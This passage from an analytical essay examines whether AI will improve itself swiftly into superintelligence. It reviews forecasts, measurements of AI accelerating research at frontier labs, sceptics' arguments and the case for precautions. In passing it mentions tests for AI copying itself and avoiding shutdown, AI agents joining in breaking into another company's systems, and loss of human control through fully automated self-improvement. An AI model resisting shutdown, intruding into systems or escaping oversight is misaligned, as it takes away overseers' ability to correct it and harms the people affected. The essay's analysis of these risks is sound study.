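Good kept changing his predicted date. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

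A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. About 27 per cent expected a computer with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent expected one in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the most cautious group did best, though perhaps not by much.

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and expected too little progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored the previous 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate prediction, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, and had predicted that models would score 32 per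 cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

Todd's review covers a short period, and a forecaster who misjudges a benchmark can still be right about human-level AI. Still, the review weakens one popular argument for doubt, that AI researchers always promise too much. That was a fair description of the 1960s, and Dreyfus used it effectively, but anyone who applied it in 2025 would have made worse predictions than the people they distrusted.

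In their 1955 proposal, the organizers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and "improve themselves". Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that none of the proposal's tasks was complete. Machines now plainly use language and solve such problems, and they arguably form abstractions and concepts. The takeoff claim starts with the remaining task, self-improvement.

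### Has anyone created AI?

Schwartz's prediction depended on whether artificial intelligences "can be created at all", and whether they have been depends on what counts as one. The bookseller's description of his book on the limits of AI refers to systems with human or superhuman ability in areas people regard as mental. If one area is enough, Deep Blue met the condition in 1997. In that case, Schwartz was wrong that a superintelligence would follow "swiftly", since 29 years have passed without one. But he presumably had something more general in mind.

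*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report by Google DeepMind researchers, offers a stricter standard. According to sensemaker's summary in *After AGI*, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly the general cognitive ability of a single human, and superintelligence is a system, or a group of systems, that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every field. Chalmers's "AI", a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, is close to AGI in this sense.

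Today's best models probably meet the average-human standard for desk work, since an average person cannot translate between dozens of languages or prove a new theorem. The case against is that the models' abilities are uneven, they still need people to direct much of their longer work, and much of the evidence for their ability comes from tasks with clear answers. The condition has not been met if it also requires physical skill or the ability to do any job a person can learn.

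Nobody has built Good's ultraintelligent machine, which has to surpass every person at everything. If it existed, people would have no reason to keep leading AI research. But Good's mechanism can start working before such a machine exists, as soon as AI contributes seriously to AI research. Several people have now tried to measure whether AI does.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put 'leads' in quotation marks. This caution seems wise, because the estimate rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models and people supervised the work that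 Claude led.

Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure Claude's share of the work, not how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74 per cent as long, which makes it only about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

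Anthropic has also published figures on Claude's judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent the following April. Lighthill had said that a machine without feeling could not tell which problems are the right ones. Choosing a next step is a smaller task than choosing a problem, but it requires the same kind of ability.

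The newest measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to late October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

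The uncertainty is greater than that interval suggests. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

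*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power spent on training models, does not explain the acceleration. They think other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

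Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The full evidence may make the case stronger or weaker, though METR was free to state its main conclusions. Public and private statements can differ substantially. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but added in the private version of the same report that AI was plausibly already more than doubling it.

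Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

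Then, in an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here means AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. If ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, a laboratory needs more and more help just to keep up its old pace, so AI could be a major factor in progress that is not accelerating. The remark is therefore not necessarily a reversal, though the situation may also have changed in a few weeks. In any case, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index.

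### How much faster must the researchers be?

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. If they had supplied half of earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total.
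2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, tripling the output takes nine times the labor.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and estimates four to nine times the labor, or perhaps ten by now. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. These figures are close, but staff may misjudge their own productivity, and the second step depends on a very simple model of research.

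Others get different answers from different assumptions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses an earlier Anthropic model, guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would double overall progress. Anthropic had suggested at the time that a doubling would take about ten times the boost it was seeing, or roughly a fortyfold boost. So a laboratory whose researchers really were ten times as fast would be well past a doubling by Redwood's guess, but nowhere near it by Anthropic's.

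### What would settle "swiftly"

Cotra writes that if each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Either outcome would justify the word Schwartz used.

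But one doubling does not show that progress is compounding. A laboratory that doubles its pace once and stays there makes six years of progress, at the old rate, in three years. A laboratory whose pace doubles every year makes two, four and then eight years of progress, or fourteen in all. The two look the same after the first year, and the evidence from Anthropic covers only about a year.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This is some evidence for compounding, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. *When AI Builds AI*, by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. It adds that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

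The best evidence for "swiftly" would be progress that kept accelerating through 2027 while training compute grew no faster than before, with the acceleration showing up at several companies and on messy, open-ended work as well as benchmarks. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows.

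The best evidence against the takeoff claim would be a laboratory where AI led nearly all the research and progress went no faster than it does now. That would mean the problems were getting harder as quickly as the researchers were getting better, or that experiments and chips had become the limit. A slowdown at a company whose AI led only a quarter of the work would be much weaker evidence, because Good's argument applies only once machines have taken over the research.

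How long to wait before rejecting the takeoff claim depends on whose version is being tested. Schwartz gave no number for "swiftly", but ten years of ordinary progress after machines took over most AI research would be hard to reconcile with it. Those ten years would not refute Chalmers, because by "soon after" he meant within decades. Good's argument has no deadline.

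## Whether today's sceptics separate the two questions

The early critics mostly doubted that machines would match people, and few of them discussed what would happen if machines did. Several of the best-known sceptics of 2026 instead accept that AI is already very capable, or will be, but doubt that anything sudden will follow. Other sceptics still doubt that anyone can build machines that surpass people, and some think the subject distracts from harm that AI is doing now.

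### Doubts about whether anyone can build it

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith are the most uncompromising. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that the brain is too complex for any mathematical model to capture, and that computers can run only mathematical models. The reassurance in their subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, depends on that argument, so a reader who rejects the argument has no reason to feel reassured.

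The computer scientist Cal Newport is more cautious. His *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) appeared in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said online that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Newport replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. He wrote that nobody knows how to make such machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, many key innovations are still missing.

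Newport also discussed the companies' answer, that their models will program better versions of themselves. He called this a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, and linked to Good's paper. The idea's age doesn't count against it, but the companies use it differently than Good did. Good's argument starts from a machine already better than people at everything, whereas the companies, as Newport describes them, expect self-improvement to bring today's models to that point. Self-improvement is then part of how superintelligence would be built, so anyone who doubts self-improvement will work also has a reason to doubt that superintelligence is feasible.

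Newport therefore doesn't accept conditional takeoff, at least for the descendants of today's models. In his title he concedes only that the attempt can do harm even if it fails, much as critics of military AI argued in the 1980s.

### Yann LeCun: better methods first, with people in charge

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's models. He now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is trying a different approach. In a lecture in April, he said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

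*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses LeCun's reasons. A pure language model produces its answer word by word. LeCun thinks an intelligent machine should instead search for an answer by predicting what each possible action would lead to and choosing the best. This requires what he calls a world model, which has to leave out most details. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking every molecule, and a machine that learns from video likewise has to ignore whatever it can't predict.

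LeCun adds that search is usually intractable. In the 1950s Newell and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver on the theory that a machine can solve any problem if it can check proposed solutions. They overlooked the combinatorial explosion, which also troubled Schwartz.

LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, so he doubts only present methods and short timescales. Asked in February whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", presumably meaning his lifetime (*LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026).

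LeCun expects people to stay in control if AI succeeds. Even if AI systems become better than scientists at research, he says, "we will still be their boss". He compares the relationship to that of an adviser and a PhD student, but admits that a PhD student is eventually supposed to become independent. He expects machines to be different because people use them as tools to help themselves. That explains why people would want to stay in charge, but it doesn't explain why they would be able to.

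*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of sceptical arguments, quotes LeCun giving another reason. He says that evolution gave people their desire for resources and influence, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. Yampolskiy replies that research shows these drives can appear without anyone building them in. Russell argued much the same in the dispute over Searle's review. Neither of LeCun's reasons is about speed, so he could accept a takeoff and still expect people to direct it.

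Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, also thinks language models are inadequate. He nevertheless wanted precautions, and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

People who doubt present methods can also expect AI to advance very quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. One reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw no sign of this. Patel largely agrees with him about today's tools, so they disagree about how long the tools' weaknesses will last.

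### Narayanan and Kapoor: capable AI with slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most influential alternative to talk of superintelligence. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world, rather than "a separate species". They have repeatedly said that they are not AI sceptics.

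They argue that AI affects people when someone deploys it, and that deployment is slow. Narayanan gave examples in a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job before AI, so speeding it up leaves most of the job as slow as before. New medical treatments often need trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, however quickly AI invents them.

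Narayanan's view of self-improving AI has changed. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They also said that such self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are mostly outside the system. Since they rejected a fast takeoff, they saw no need to imagine a more distant future.

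By July, Narayanan was telling the conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He said such self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory, though the phrase might mean only that a model tests many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work. He went further in a September note responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He wrote that people can stay in control as long as they still oversee AI research at enough points, but that "full" recursive self-improvement, with no such points left, could end that control. He thought full recursive self-improvement was a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

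A year earlier, he and Kapoor had written that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The later warning doesn't strictly contradict this, since control may be easy only while people are involved. But he now treats self-improvement as more feasible and more dangerous than he did in 2025, though he still denies that it would lead automatically to superintelligence. The danger he describes doesn't require superintelligence, because a company whose staff no longer understand how their models are made has lost control of its research even if the models are no more capable than before.

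His reasons for doubting superintelligence vary in strength. The title of his October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), sums up the most persuasive one. Clinical trials, laws and factories limit what intelligence can accomplish, and a program cannot remove those limits by rewriting itself. But this is mainly an argument about how quickly the world would change. Machines could far surpass people in mathematics, programming and AI research while hospitals were still testing the first drugs those machines designed.

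Narayanan also points out that chaos makes it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, and he thinks many tasks have similar limits that people have nearly reached. If he is right, machines could do little better than people at those tasks but could still surpass them at the rest. He and Kapoor have made testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people using simple tools at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

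Finally, he argues that people owe their abilities mostly to learning and tools, and that AI is another tool, so the contest would be between machines alone and people using machines. Working with a machine helps only while the person adds something. Dreyfus recommended the same partnership in chess, where a grandmaster now adds very little to the best programs.

Reed (2026) also grants that machines could take over AI research, but argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this would not be sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Narayanan has a related worry, that AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check than at tasks that require creativity.

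### Superintelligence as a distraction

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat promises of utopia and warnings of extinction as two kinds of hype that hide the harm companies are doing now. Amber Sinha, an editor at Tech Policy Press, made a similar complaint in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), after President Trump told the United Nations that September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Sinha wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that month, and that such language misdirects public concern and derails policy.

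In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) also questions motives, arguing that technology leaders present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. This may well describe some of them, but their claims about AI could serve their companies and still be true. Yampolskiy argues that companies that fear regulation have the opposite motive, to play down the danger, and compares them to tobacco companies.

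A critic who calls talk of superintelligence a distraction needs to believe that superintelligence is unlikely or far off, because discussing something likely to arrive in three years would hardly distract from the real problems. Luciano Floridi stated this premise openly in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, written around 2016. He quoted Good, called true AI "utterly implausible", and told readers to stop worrying about science fiction and turn to AI's actual challenges. His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft removed from Twitter after 16 hours because users had taught it to post Nazi slogans. Tay showed that a weak program can do harm, which doesn't rule out a strong one doing more.

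Weizenbaum's complaint was more robust because it did not depend on AI failing. A person can also reject talk of superintelligence without calling AI normal, a label the education writer Audrey Watters refuses in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026).

### What forecasters disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied why informed people disagree about the danger of AI. It published the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in 2024. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarizes the study. Half of the 22 participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and half were concerned that it would. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned participants were all experts. Both groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight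 weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Date when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

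"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. The two groups hardly differed on whether it would arrive this century, so they disagreed almost entirely about what would follow. If we assume that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, we can estimate the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI by dividing each group's median forecast for catastrophe by its median forecast for powerful AI. The result is about 0.13 per cent for the sceptics and 23 per cent for the concerned. These estimates are rough because a group's two medians may come from different people, but giving both groups the same forecast for powerful AI's arrival would leave the gap almost unchanged.

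The sceptics thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, but their median date for AI becoming the main force in the world was 350 years later. Rosenberg and colleagues list the reason for this gap as an open question. Some sceptics said that machines would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. They also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants instead considered how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has led to the extinction of others.

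The discussion changed almost nobody's mind. The researchers looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups' views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 points. Rosenberg wrote again about the limits of such discussions in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

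The study can't show what people who doubt that AI will succeed think would happen if it did, because the organizers chose participants for their views on risk and nearly all of them expected powerful AI. The study was also small, and the organizers found the concerned experts through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

In November 2026, the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated takeoff itself. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he too expects very capable AI and disagrees mainly about how suddenly it will come.

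### Do people who think it impossible grant the danger?

Yampolskiy's survey comes closer to this question. He sorts objections to worrying about AI into six groups (priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous), but these don't separate feasibility from consequences. He lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "Superintelligence Would (Probably) Not Be Catastrophic" together as technical objections, though the second would still matter to someone who had given up the first.

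Yampolskiy writes that most people who think superintelligence impossible give it a very small probability, though usually not zero, and that they "typically agree" it could be harmful if it existed. If he is right, Schwartz's combination of views is common. But this is Yampolskiy's impression of the literature, not a survey result. He also firmly takes one side, and compares some of his opponents to people who deny climate change.

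Even if he is right, the sceptics have conceded only that a superintelligence could do harm. They have not conceded conditional takeoff, because they have not agreed that human-level AI would lead to a superintelligence. Someone can think a superintelligence would be terrible and still expect machines to take centuries to get there from the human level.

In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, quoted by Yampolskiy, expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel members were AI researchers, and they were questioning these consequences rather than the value of their own field.

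### Preparing for something you doubt

Anyone who accepts that the consequences of success would be severe has some reason to prepare, even if they think AI will probably fail. Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, illustrated this with a bus driver who is driving all of humanity towards a cliff as fast as possible and says "trust me, we'll run out of gas before we get there". The driver may be right about the fuel, but the passengers have no protection if the driver is wrong.

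Russell was objecting to AI researchers who deny that their own field will reach its goals. His criticism applies fairly to anyone who tries to build human-level AI and calls the work safe because they expect to fail. It doesn't apply to LeCun, who expects to succeed eventually, or to Newport, who objects to trying at all. It also assumes that success would be disastrous, which many of today's sceptics deny.

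How much preparation a doubter should support depends on the probabilities and the losses involved. Suppose, as an invented example, that a takeoff would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. A government can pay for independent tests of leading models and a reliable way to halt a dangerous training run, and these precautions would cut that chance by one-tenth. If takeoff were certain, they would be worth 0.1 × 0.1 × $100 trillion, or $1 trillion on average. The doubter then multiplies this figure by the chance of takeoff.

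| Chance of takeoff | Average value of the precautions |
|---|---|
| 20% | $200 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in a million | $1 million |

If the precautions cost $5 billion, someone who gives takeoff a 1 per cent chance should support them, but someone who gives it a 0.1 per cent chance should not. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of an argument that AI is impossible can fall between these figures. If they give AI a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if the argument is wrong, and takeoff a 70 per cent chance after that, the overall chance of takeoff is 0.35 per cent. The precautions are then worth $3.5 billion, less than they cost. Erdil and Kokotajlo both give takeoff a far higher chance than is needed to justify the precautions. They agreed that the difference between their forecasts is not huge and that the world needs a plan either way.

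### Replies to the case for preparing

If the possible loss has no limit, the argument does not favour any course of action. Yampolskiy suggests multiplying even the tiniest probability by "the infinite value of the Universe". Every danger with any chance at all then has infinite weight, and so does the chance that preparing will make things worse. Russell reports a sceptic's version of this complaint, that nobody worries about black holes appearing near the Earth, so nobody should worry about superintelligent AI. The comparison is poor, because nobody is trying to make such a black hole, while several companies say they are working towards AI that improves itself. But the complaint is fair against anyone who relies only on the size of the loss. If the loss is finite, the doubter needs evidence about AI to think the chance is nearer one in a hundred than one in a million.

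Attention and money are also scarce. A $5 billion programme that brings $10 billion of benefit is still a bad choice if spending the same money on vaccination would bring $50 billion. Yampolskiy answers that a safe superintelligence could help solve all the other problems, but this will not persuade someone who doubts there will be one. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue more convincingly, in a longer survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, that much of the research helps with both near-term and long-term problems. Testing models for dangerous behaviour is useful even if nobody builds a superintelligence. Still, if a legislature holds only one AI debate a year and devotes it to extinction, surveillance will not be debated.

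It may also be too early to prepare. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who said that designing specific safety mechanisms for human-level AI was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They answer that AI already operates in the world, and that safety work may take longer than building the AI. Littman's comparison was reasonable when he made it in 2015, but it is much weaker since July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in breaking into another company's systems.

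The most serious reply is that preparation can itself do harm. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Suppose the precautions in the example had this effect and added one chance in a thousand of a $20 trillion disaster. That would cost $20 billion on average, twice what the precautions are worth to someone who gives takeoff a 1 per cent chance. A doubter should take this especially seriously, because concentrated power could do harm whether or not there is a takeoff.

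These replies are strongest against expensive or drastic measures and weaker against a rule that applies only if the feared event begins, such as Narayanan's proposal to regulate fully closed-loop self-improvement. Someone who thinks no company will reach that point should expect the rule to restrict nobody. Regulators would still have to define the point and pay people to watch for it, but that is a small burden for protection in case the sceptic is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that agreeing on policy matters more than sharing beliefs.

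### How far the old pattern fits

Schwartz's position is still a useful model for someone who doubts that present methods will work. LeCun shares part of Schwartz's reason, but LeCun's doubts about language models don't settle what would happen if another approach succeeded. Newport resembles Dreyfus because both answered a claim about self-improving machines mainly by attacking the forecasters' belief that they could build such machines.

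It is misleading to use this history to suggest that sceptics generally grant takeoff. Narayanan accepts much of what Schwartz doubted, but he doubts the takeoff that Schwartz was willing to grant. That even critics in the 1980s expected a superintelligence to follow if AI succeeded gives him no new reason to expect one. Persuading him would take an argument about clinical trials, creativity and the other bottlenecks he describes. The sceptics in the 2023 study would need such an argument too, because most of them already expected powerful AI this century.

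The timescale has also shortened. In the 1980s, a critic who thought AI was a century away could grant that it would be dangerous and reasonably leave the problem to later generations. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two forecasters in Patel's debate, gives a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.
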